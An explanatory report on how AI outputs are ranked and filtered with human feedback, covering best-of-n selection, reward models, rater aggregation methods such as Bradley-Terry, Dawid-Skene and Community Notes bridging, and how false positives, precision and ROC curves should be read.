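# Ranking and filtering AI outputs with human feedback, and what false positives cost

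## What does it mean to rank or filter a model's outputs?

Ranking and filtering are two ways of deciding which of an AI system's outputs people see. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes an answer piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Some answers will be better than others, and some may be unfit to show. Developers therefore often generate several answers and choose among them, or check a single answer before showing it. They rely on human judgement for the check because people can recognise a helpful or an offensive answer far more easily than they can write a rule for one. The same methods work for images, video, computer code and plans for robots, but text is the simplest case.

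### From candidates to a choice

The process starts with candidates, which are outputs that the model has generated and that users may or may not see. A scorer then gives each candidate a number. The scorer can be a group of people with pooled ratings, or a model that has learned to predict such ratings. A selection rule turns the numbers into a decision.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt, and the model writes four candidate answers. A scorer gives each answer two ratings from 0 to 1, one for quality and one for safety.

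| Candidate | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Blot it, rinse it in cold water, soak it in detergent, then wash it." | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| B. "Wash the shirt." | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| C. "Soak it for ten minutes in bleach mixed with ammonia. The stain will vanish." | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| D. "Red wine gets its colour from grape skins." | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Candidate C is dangerous, because mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas. But it is specific, confident and well written, so a scorer that judges answers by how helpful they look could easily rank it first.

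Ranking means ordering the candidates by score and showing the top one or few. On quality alone, the order is C, A, B, D, so the user gets C, the bleach recipe. Engineers call the method best-of-n when the system generates n candidates (here, four) and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Filtering means comparing each candidate with a threshold, without regard to the others. A quality threshold of 0.6 lets A and C through and holds back B and D. At 0.9 nothing passes, and the system has to generate again, report that it has no answer, or send the question to a person.

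Ranking never returns an empty result. If the model had written four dangerous answers, one of them would still have come first. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace the problem to the way developers usually collect human feedback. Raters choose the better of two answers, so a model trained on their choices learns which answer is better but not whether either is good enough. Rho and Lee propose letting raters reject all the answers, and they use rejection as the zero point of the scale. If raters pick candidate A 60% of the time and reject the whole set 20% of the time, A's score is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.2, about 1.1. Any score above zero counts as acceptable. A system can then hold back even its best candidate and pass the customer to a human agent. In Rho and Lee's experiments, a version set up for this purpose let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers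 than ordinary best-of-n.

A filter also needs scores that mean the same thing from one question to the next, while a ranking needs only the right order among the answers to one question. Adding 0.2 to every quality score in the table would leave the ranking unchanged, but B would rise to 0.65 and pass the 0.6 threshold. Even the right order can be hard to get. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had the language model GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its picks with reference scores. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Ties caused much of the problem. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score in about 67% of comparisons. If all four shirt answers tied, a random pick would have a one in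 four chance of being the bleach answer. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two answers side by side, on a separate set of pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%.

### Filtering first, then ranking

Many systems combine the two methods by removing candidates that fail a minimum requirement and ranking the rest. In the shirt example, a safety threshold of 0.5 removes candidate C despite its high quality score, and A ranks first among the remaining three.

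Google's chatbot LaMDA was an early large example. As Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe it, the basic model sampled 16 candidates and returned the one with the highest score, which depended on the candidate's length and on how probable the model itself found the text. No human rating entered into that choice. The team then paid crowdworkers to label responses. Five people judged whether a response was sensible, specific and interesting, and three "yes" votes settled each point. For safety, a response passed if at least two of three people found no breach of each safety objective. LaMDA learned to predict these labels, so one model both wrote the candidates and scored them. The system discarded every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the others by this sum:

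3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

P is the predicted probability of a "yes". If candidate A has probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, its weighted sum is 3.5 out of a possible 5, which gives the 0.70 in the table. The developers gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well across their measures. Safety and quality both rose significantly over the basic model, but the developers had also trained LaMDA further on dialogues cleaned by the same scorers, so the gains do not measure the effect of the filter alone.

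More recent systems keep this order of steps and often replace the safety prediction with automatic tests. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, had four code-writing models produce eight candidate programs for each of 25 tasks. The system discarded any program that did not parse, load its imports or run on one sample, then scored the rest and returned the top one. If no program passed, it returned nothing, which happened on 12% of tasks with one model and 16% with another. The researchers sent the second model the list of failed checks for a single revision, and the share of empty results fell to 4%. Each of the programs fixed this way had lacked an import. An empty result can therefore be more informative than a poor top pick, because the failed checks can show what to fix.

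Across all their experiments, which also covered robot plans and question answering, Ramesh and Huang found that the largest gains came from combining hard checks with a comparison of candidates. Tuning the weights of the softer scores for each task brought no measurable improvement, because the scores of the candidates that passed the hard checks were too close for new weights to change the winner. They also caution that the winner has only beaten the other candidates on the available checks and is not guaranteed to be correct.

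Developers can also choose to return a doubtful result rather than none. The coding tool Trae filters candidate patches (small changes to a program) with regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. If no patch passes, Trae's developers have it keep them all, because a correct patch can fail some of these tests. A vote in the next stage then helps to choose one, so in this case the system ranks the patches without filtering any out.

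### Who does the scoring

Human feedback enters this process in two ways. People can rate the output under consideration, as when several reviewers read a machine-written note before the public sees it. People can also rate earlier outputs, and a model learns from those ratings to score new outputs that nobody has read. A scorer that learns from human preferences to predict which output people would prefer is called a reward model.

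Rating every output directly takes time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took an average of 56 to 57 seconds for a simple judgement, excluding long idle pauses. At LaMDA's five raters per response, the four answers to the shirt question would need 20 judgements, or nearly 20 minutes of human work. Harder material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult queries, and one comparison took 419 seconds, about seven minutes. That is too slow for a live chat, so direct rating is better suited to outputs that many people will read and that can wait an hour or a day.

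A direct rating does not settle the matter either, because people are not fully consistent with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their comparisons after three days. In 68.0% of 75 comparisons, the participant preferred the same response both times. This rose to 73.9% when they had first rated the response "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". Ten people are a small sample, but one would expect preferences to be less stable when the responses seem close in quality.

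The form of the question also matters. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, cites about 89% agreement between raters who answered yes-or-no checklists. It contrasts this with an earlier project that used multi-level scores, where one trial ended with a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1, meaning raters agreed little more than they would by chance. The 89% figure is not corrected for chance, so the two can't be compared directly and the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap fits the paper's explanation that raters split over borderline cases when they must choose between a 3 and a 4.

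A learned scorer needs human labour only at the start, when people label its training data. Thoppilan and colleagues called collecting LaMDA's labels expensive, time-consuming and complex. Once trained, the model can score new candidates without human labour, but each score is a guess at how people would have judged the candidate. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million pairs of responses, most of them selected automatically with the help of a smaller set of human labels. One of their larger models, with eight billion parameters, scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and 70.6% on a test of real human preferences, where guessing would score about 50%. Some of the shortfall may arise because people often contradict themselves. Even so, a scorer like this would misjudge many pairs, and nobody would be reading the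 responses to catch its mistakes.

### Two opposite mistakes with one name

A filter accepts or rejects each output, and either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Their names depend on which decision counts as "positive". For a harm detector, a positive means the output is bad, while for an acceptance test it means the output is good enough. Wrongly rejecting a good output is therefore a false positive for the harm detector but a false negative for the acceptance test, even when both do the same job.

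| What happens | In the shirt example | Harm detector | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer, held back | The system blocks C | True positive | True negative |
| Bad answer, shown | C reaches the user | False negative | False positive |
| Good answer, held back | The system blocks A | False positive | False negative |
| Good answer, shown | A reaches the user | True negative | True positive |

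Researchers use "false positive" in both senses. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which concerns harm detectors, gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A detector that reacts to the word "bomb" produces a false positive by flagging this harmless worry about an exam. This detector checks the user's request, but the same logic applies to checking an answer. For Rho and Lee, who use an acceptance test, a false positive is an unacceptable answer that the test approves. Ramesh and Huang use the term the same way, and want hard checks with few false positives, meaning that a candidate that passes is acceptable on the point checked.

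What counts as a false positive depends on whether a filter is described as detecting harmful material or acceptable material. The harm detector in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) was tested on 238 harmless cases and 369 violations. It flagged one harmless case and missed six violations, so it made one false positive and six false negatives. If "positive" meant "acceptable" instead of "harmful", the same results would be six false positives and one false negative. A reader who sees only "few false positives" therefore cannot tell whether the system rarely blocks good material or rarely lets bad material through.

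A false positive from a harm detector blocks a good output, while one from an acceptance test lets a bad output through. From here on, this report therefore names the kind of check whenever the term appears.

The harm from either mistake depends on what the output is used for. Rho and Lee note that people tolerate imperfect answers less when a factual question demands precision than when the request is creative. If an acceptance test's false positive in a code editor is a line with a misspelt function name, the program stops with an error as soon as the programmer runs it, and she loses a minute deleting the line. If the false positive in a medical chatbot is an answer that states a dose ten times too high, no error message appears, and the patient may find out only after he has taken it.

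## How are many people's judgements combined into one score?

The simplest method is to average the ratings. If 14 of 20 people call an answer helpful, its score is 0.7. This works well when every candidate has many ratings, but often a candidate has only a few, and their average can be far from the average a larger group would give. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, a blog post by Evan Miller, compares an item with two positive ratings and no negative ones to an item with 100 positive ratings and one negative. Averaging ranks the first item higher, at 100% against 99%.

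### Pulling small samples towards a default

Statisticians correct for this with shrinkage, which means pulling each score towards a default value, and pulling harder when there are few ratings. A common version adds a fixed number of imaginary ratings to every item:

score = (C × m + sum of the real ratings) / (C + number of real ratings)

Here m is the default, usually the average across all items, and C is the number of imaginary ratings. If past answers averaged 0.6 and C is 10, the item with two positive ratings scores (6 + 2)/12, or 0.67, and the item with 100 positive ratings out of 101 scores (6 + 100)/111, or 0.95. The right C depends on how much the items differ. If most answers are about equally good, an unusual score from a handful of people is probably luck, so C should be large.

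Shrinkage can also account for which mistake is worse. In a later post, *Bayesian Average Ratings*, Miller (2012) suggests treating it as five times worse to rank an item too high than too low. An item's score is then the approval rate that it has only a one in six chance of falling below. The item with two positive ratings scores 0.55, and the one with 100 out of 101 scores 0.97. An unrated item scores 0.17 because ranking an item too high carries the heavier penalty, not because anyone assumed it was bad.

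An average also hides how people are divided. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that both win 60% approval in a yes-or-no vote. On a finer scale, opinions on abortion might cluster at the two ends and opinions on traffic near the middle.

Kagrecha and colleagues tested how much a finer scale helps in estimating what a larger group thinks. On an 11-point scale, 39 crowdworkers from Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. The researchers used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict the other 19 workers' answers. They compared a shrunken average with a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The network could learn,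 for instance, that one worker was harsher than the rest.

When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, the network hardly helped, needing about 17 people to match what averaging achieved with 18. It needed 44% fewer people than averaging on a five-point scale and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale. The network helped more on the finer scales because averaging treats each point on the scale as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "did this person score 3 or lower?", and ignores how much lower the score was.

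These questions were about attitudes, not AI outputs, and training the network required extra answers. The researchers also ran a version closer to how developers train reward models, where the saving on a five-point scale was 29%. They estimate that the extra answers would reduce this to about 20% in a project with 10,000 items.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Raters often choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each candidate a score, s, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

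P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. (The constant e is about 2.718.) If the gap is zero, each candidate wins half the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

Suppose that raters prefer A to B in three of four comparisons, and B to C in three of four. Odds of three to one correspond to a score gap of ln 3, the natural logarithm of 3, which is about 1.1. The gaps add up, so A leads C by twice ln 3, or ln 9. That corresponds to odds of nine to one, so A should beat C 90% of the time. This prediction doesn't require anyone to compare A with C. The number of comparisons that can be skipped grows quickly as candidates are added, since 100 candidates form 4,950 pairs.

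Only the differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. One way to set a zero is to include an option to reject every answer, as Rho and Lee do.

The model also assumes that candidates can be ranked on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by three to one, the best fit gives all three candidates the same score and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, found many such cycles in AI models' judgements. When the language model GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, its choices contained at least one cycle for 64% of the problems in a coding test and 38% in a mathematics test. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and one odd choice among them can be enough to create a cycle. These figures don't directly measure how often human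 raters' preferences form cycles.

### What a reward model learns when people disagree

Bradley-Terry scores cover only the candidates that people have compared, whereas a reward model can also score new ones. It is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a score, r. Developers train it on pairs in which a rater chose one answer and rejected the other, and they adjust the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

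loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

If the network scores the chosen answer ln 3 higher than the rejected one, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 75%, and the loss is 0.29. If it scores the rejected answer higher by the same margin, the loss is 1.39. Each adjustment therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other.

When raters disagree about a pair of answers, the network learns a smaller gap between their scores. If three of four raters prefer A, the loss is smallest when A's score is ln 3 higher than B's. But the network learns the same gap whether all four raters were unsure or three firmly preferred A and one firmly preferred B. Developers often discard the strength of preferences as well. Kagrecha and colleagues point out that several major projects ask raters how much better one answer is, then keep only which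 answer won or whether the two tied.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater but does not appear in the training data, such as the rater's income or how the rater interpreted the instructions. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the usual training method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

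The Borda winner is not always the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most raters prefer A, and it would put A first if C were removed.

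B may be a reasonable compromise here, since nobody ranks it last. In other cases a minority loses something important. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose one point of satisfaction when they see the information and 20% gain 20 points. The average gain is 3.2 points per user, yet 80% of the votes go against mentioning the grant, because the votes record only which answer each person preferred, not how much it mattered to them.

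Collecting more comparisons does not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average benefit. The usual method does get the order right if the hidden influences spread people's opinions in the same way for every answer, but the Pell Grant example breaks that condition because the grant matters enormously to some people and hardly at all to others. They acknowledge that counting strength of feeling also has a drawback, because it gives more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences. Borda counting can also reward dishonesty. In the example with three answers, A's supporters could make A win by claiming to prefer C to B.

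Their proposed remedy is a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people disagreed or applied different standards. The researchers tested the model on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, half labelled for which answer was more helpful and half for which was less harmful. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The new model did so for 13.4% when each answer was judged by the very bottom of its range, but for 32.1% without that rule, so the improvement came from the rule and not from the ranges alone. With the rule, the new model picked the more helpful answer on harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

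### Estimating who is reliable

The methods so far give every rater the same weight, although some read carefully and others click at random. Testing raters is easy when someone knows the correct answers, but often nobody does. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for medical records, where the patient's true response may not be available, by estimating the correct answers and the raters' error rates together.

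The method can start with the majority vote as a first guess at each answer. It then compares each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of mistake. Next, it re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the result differs from the majority vote. Their two categories are numbered, but they could stand for "unsafe" and "safe". Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe and three raters judge one answer.

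| Rater | Says "unsafe" when the answer is unsafe | Says "unsafe" when the answer is safe | Label for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Safe |

With a 20% base rate of unsafe answers, the probability that an answer is unsafe and gets these labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or about 0.010. The probability that it is safe and gets them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 0.077. The chance that this answer is unsafe is the first figure divided by the sum of the two, or 11%, even though two of the three raters called it unsafe. This is partly because the base rate is low. If half of all answers were unsafe, the same labels would imply a 34% chance.

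The method gives no weight to a rater who says "unsafe" 90% of the time whatever the answer, because those labels carry no information. It can still use a biased rater's labels if they depend on the answer. When such a rater, who flags nearly everything, passes an answer, that is good evidence that the answer is safe.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to a task in which up to 25 crowdworkers chose the meaning of a word in a sentence. It produced a high-confidence label for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the labels cost less than half as much as conventional ones. The method calculates confidence from its own assumptions, so a high-confidence label can still be wrong.

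The method's main assumptions are that a correct answer exists and that raters make their mistakes independently. If nine of ten raters don't know that a bleach recipe for removing a wine stain is dangerous, they will all make the same mistake and approve it. The method will then rate those nine as accurate and the tenth, a chemist who objects, as less reliable.

### How often raters agree

Percentage agreement can mislead when one label is rare. If two raters each call 5% of answers unsafe but never pick the same ones, they still agree on the other 90%, which both call safe. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about −0.05 for these raters, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a high kappa does not show that raters are right because, as Passonneau and Carpenter note, two people who always gave the wrong answer would agree perfectly.

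In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined the same Anthropic comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used. They ran eight highly rated reward models on each pair and counted how many gave the same preference as the human label.

| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
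| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

For about a quarter of the labels, fewer than half of the reward models agreed with the human rater. Some of these labels were plainly wrong. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. But this doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels were wrong, because reward models also learn from human preferences and can share one another's mistakes.

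To find the reasons for the disagreements, the researchers had three people judge 160 of the pairs again and explain their choices. The raters could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Their agreement was fair to moderate by the usual reading of kappa, with values from just above 0.2 to above 0.4. Among pairs where no reward model's preference matched the original label and the new raters also voted against it, the researchers attributed 64% to a mistake by the original rater.

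Labelling mistakes accounted for only 2% of the cases where the three new raters disagreed with one another. In 37% the raters differed in how strict they were, in 29% they applied different criteria, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste, such as what to do on a trip. The sample is small, but it suggests that much disagreement would remain even if every rater were careful.

Yeh and colleagues also built an automatic method for cleaning the data. A language model trained on the cleaned version won or tied against one trained on the original in 77% of comparisons. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so people might have chosen differently.

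Whether to remove disagreement depends on its source. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) separates noise, which comes from things like inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which reflects real differences in experience and belief. If two people count the words in a document and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, there may be no single correct label.

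Pressing raters to agree can make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence that used detailed rules to get high agreement between raters. The raters did agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

### Looking for agreement across camps

Bridging starts from the idea that approval means more when it comes from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. In the early version, called Birdwatch, a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group of like-minded raters could reach that figure alone. The platform replaced this rule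 with a bridging algorithm in March 2022 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how the algorithm works. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and an "unhelpful" one as 0, and it predicts each rating with this sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

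The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous a particular rater is. The factors represent viewpoint. The predicted rating goes up if the rater's factor and the note's factor have the same sign, and down if the signs differ. The algorithm estimates the factors from who rates which notes alike, without data on anyone's politics. The note intercept is the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't account for, and it is used as the note's score.

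This simplified example of the effect omits the overall mean and the rater intercepts. It has 80 raters in one camp, with a factor of +1, and 20 in another, with a factor of −1.

| | Approval in the first camp | Approval in the second camp | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, which matches the ratings. Averaging ranks A first because the first camp has more members, while bridging ranks B first because approval of B does not depend on viewpoint.

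A new note may have ratings from only one camp. If only the first camp had rated note A, any intercept and factor that add up to 1 would fit the ratings equally well. The algorithm chooses between them by penalising large values, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. In the simplified example, equal penalties would give an intercept of 0.5, but the heavier penalty lowers it to about 0.17 and raises the factor to 0.83. This is another example of shrinkage, and it means the algorithm attributes most of the praise to shared views until the other camp rates the note.

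In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the public sees a note once its intercept reaches 0.40. (The intercepts in the example can't be compared with this threshold because the example leaves out the overall mean.) They wanted few false positives, which here are poor notes shown to the public, but this caution also keeps more good notes hidden.

After a first run, the algorithm also compares each person's early ratings with the provisional verdicts, drops anyone who matched fewer than 66% of them, and scores the notes again. Together with a similar test of the notes people have written, this removed about half of the raters. As with Dawid and Skene's method, this filtering can remove careless raters, but also people who often disagree with the verdict for good reasons.

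Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter compared bridging with the 84% rule in a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021. People who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, and people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely. Helpfulness ratings were also higher for the bridging notes, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans. However, the team used this survey to choose the algorithm, so part of bridging's lead may be luck. A second survey in April 2022 found a 26% reduction, but it included some notes below the display threshold and did not test the 84% rule again. Bridging probably did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

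*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) confirms that the method scores notes written by AI systems the same way as notes written by people.

### Whose judgement should count?

Every way of combining ratings gives some people more say than others. A plain average favours whichever group supplies the most ratings. That is easy to defend when the raters resemble the users and little is at stake, as with the tone of a shopping assistant, but much harder in the Pell Grant example, where the people who need the information are outvoted.

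Kraus and Kroll argue that when users need to agree with a system's decisions, as in detecting toxic language, developers should train and test it on those users' judgements. One reason is that labelling mistakes can harm one group more than another. Suppose that most raters do not speak a minority dialect and mistake one of its everyday expressions for an insult. A harm detector trained on their labels will block harmless messages, and nearly all of these false positives will affect speakers of the dialect. Adding similar raters or estimating the raters' reliability would not help, because they all make the same mistake. Raters who speak the dialect could correct it, but developers have to find out who is affected and recruit them, which costs more than hiring whoever is available.

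The case for relying on experts is strongest when a question has a factual answer that most people do not know. A panel of chemists would reject the bleach recipe however convincing it sounded to everyone else. The case is weaker when the public does not trust the experts. Wojcik and colleagues cite a US survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side. They also review research on whether crowds can match professionals, which has mixed results. In one study, a large enough panel of informed crowdworkers outperformed three expert journalists, but in another, even well-informed crowds did worse than professional fact-checkers.

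Bridging avoids choosing an authority, but it can hold back statements that are true and divisive. In the example, the second camp might reject Note A because it contradicts something they believe, even if it is accurate and well sourced. The algorithm uses only the ratings, so it can't distinguish such a note from a partisan one that deserves its low score. A defender of bridging can reply that a correction does little good if the people who most need it dismiss it, but when the note is held back, readers see the misleading post with no correction.

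Bridging does not protect every minority either. The version that Wojcik and colleagues describe uses a single factor, so it captures only the division that explains the most ratings. If that division is between left and right, the algorithm would not detect low-income students on both sides as a group or give their approval extra weight. Satisfaction also differs between the groups it does detect. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

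Developers who collect separate labels for safety and quality, as LaMDA's did, can choose different judges for each. For the wine stain, chemists could decide which answers are safe enough to show, and people who have tried to wash a stained shirt could decide which of those is most useful.

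## Which measures show whether a ranking or filter works?

Some decisions will be wrong no matter how developers combine their raters' judgements. To find out how many, developers check a set of decisions against the right answers and count each kind of mistake. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and a harm detector sorts them like this.

| | Blocked | Shown |
|---|---|---|
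| Harmful outputs | 95 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) |
| Good outputs | 9,999 false positives (FP) | 989,901 true negatives (TN) |

Each of the usual rates divides one of these counts by a total, and the total determines which question the rate answers.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers for a harm detector | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the harmful outputs does it block? | 95% |
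| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | What share of the harmful outputs reaches users? | 5% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of the good outputs does it block? | 1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the blocked outputs is harmful? | 0.9% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | What share of the blocked outputs is good? | 99.1% |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, here the 9,999 good outputs that the detector blocked. Those outputs are 1% of all good outputs, which is the false positive rate, and 99% of all blocked outputs, which is the false discovery rate. A developer can therefore truthfully report a 1% false positive rate for a detector even when nearly all the outputs it blocks are good.

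Overall accuracy is even less useful. This detector is right about 99% of the outputs, but a detector that blocked nothing would be right about 99.99% of them.

### Why the base rate matters

Precision is so low here because harmful outputs are rare. The formula makes the connection explicit:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In the example, 100 of 1,000,000 outputs are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. If the developers cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% and recall stays at 95%, the detector blocks about 500 good outputs instead of 9,999. Precision rises to about 16%, so about five in six blocked outputs are still good. For half of them to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one good output in 10,500.

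Test sets often contain equal numbers of good and bad cases. On such a set, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99%. Recall and the false positive rate can carry over to real use if the cases are similar, but developers have to recalculate precision with the real base rate.

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a balanced test of this kind. It asked 26 language models to predict users' verdicts on 2,000 answers from a Chinese AI assistant, of which users had liked 1,000 and disliked 1,000. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 61.5% of the disliked answers and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the liked ones. Its precision was therefore 85%, meaning that users had disliked 85% of the answers it flagged. At the same detection and false-flag rates, its precision would be about 5% if users disliked only one answer in 100.

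A false positive rate means little without the corresponding recall. Another model in the test, DeepSeek V3, wrongly flagged just 0.3% of the liked answers, but mainly because it flagged very few answers at all. It recognised only 11.6% of the disliked ones.

For an acceptance test, the same decisions produce different rates depending on the measure. In the example with a million outputs, the false positive rate, the share of harmful outputs let through, would be 5%. Precision, the share of shown outputs that are good, would be 99.9995%, but mainly because 99.99% of the outputs were good before anyone checked them. A false positive rate measured on single outputs also understates the risk when a system keeps generating until something passes, because each bad candidate is another chance for the test to accept a bad output.

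### ROC and precision-recall curves

Lowering the score at which a harm detector blocks an output catches more harmful outputs but also blocks more good ones. A ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. A perfect detector's curve reaches the top left corner, where recall is 100% and the false positive rate is zero. Random guessing produces a diagonal line.

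Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (*Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research*, 2025). Suppose two harmful outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful output scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83.

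When harmful outputs are rare, a detector can have an excellent ROC curve and still be almost useless. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are harmful, and the detector scores them above all but 9,999 of the good ones. The area under the ROC curve is 0.99, but a reviewer who starts with the highest scores would have to read 9,999 good outputs before reaching the first harmful one.

The ROC curve hides this because it divides false positives by the large number of good outputs. *LIUBoost* (2017) notes that a large change in the number of false positives may barely change the false positive rate. In the earlier example, blocking 9,999 good outputs instead of 500 moves the detector less than 1% of the way across the plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015) that readers draw the wrong conclusion from specificity, which is the share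 of negative cases that a detector leaves alone. A 1% false positive rate is the same as a specificity of 99%, which sounds reliable.

A precision-recall curve makes the same change easy to see because it plots precision against recall. At 95% recall, precision falls from 16% with 500 false positives to 0.9% with 9,999. Random guessing has a precision equal to the base rate, here 0.01%, so a detector can do far better than chance and still have a small area under this curve.

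The two curves contain the same information when the base rate is known, since each point on one corresponds to a point on the other. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that if one detector is better throughout, it has the larger area under both curves. If the curves cross, the area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to performance at low false positive rates. When there are few cases and positives are rare, the measured precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one.

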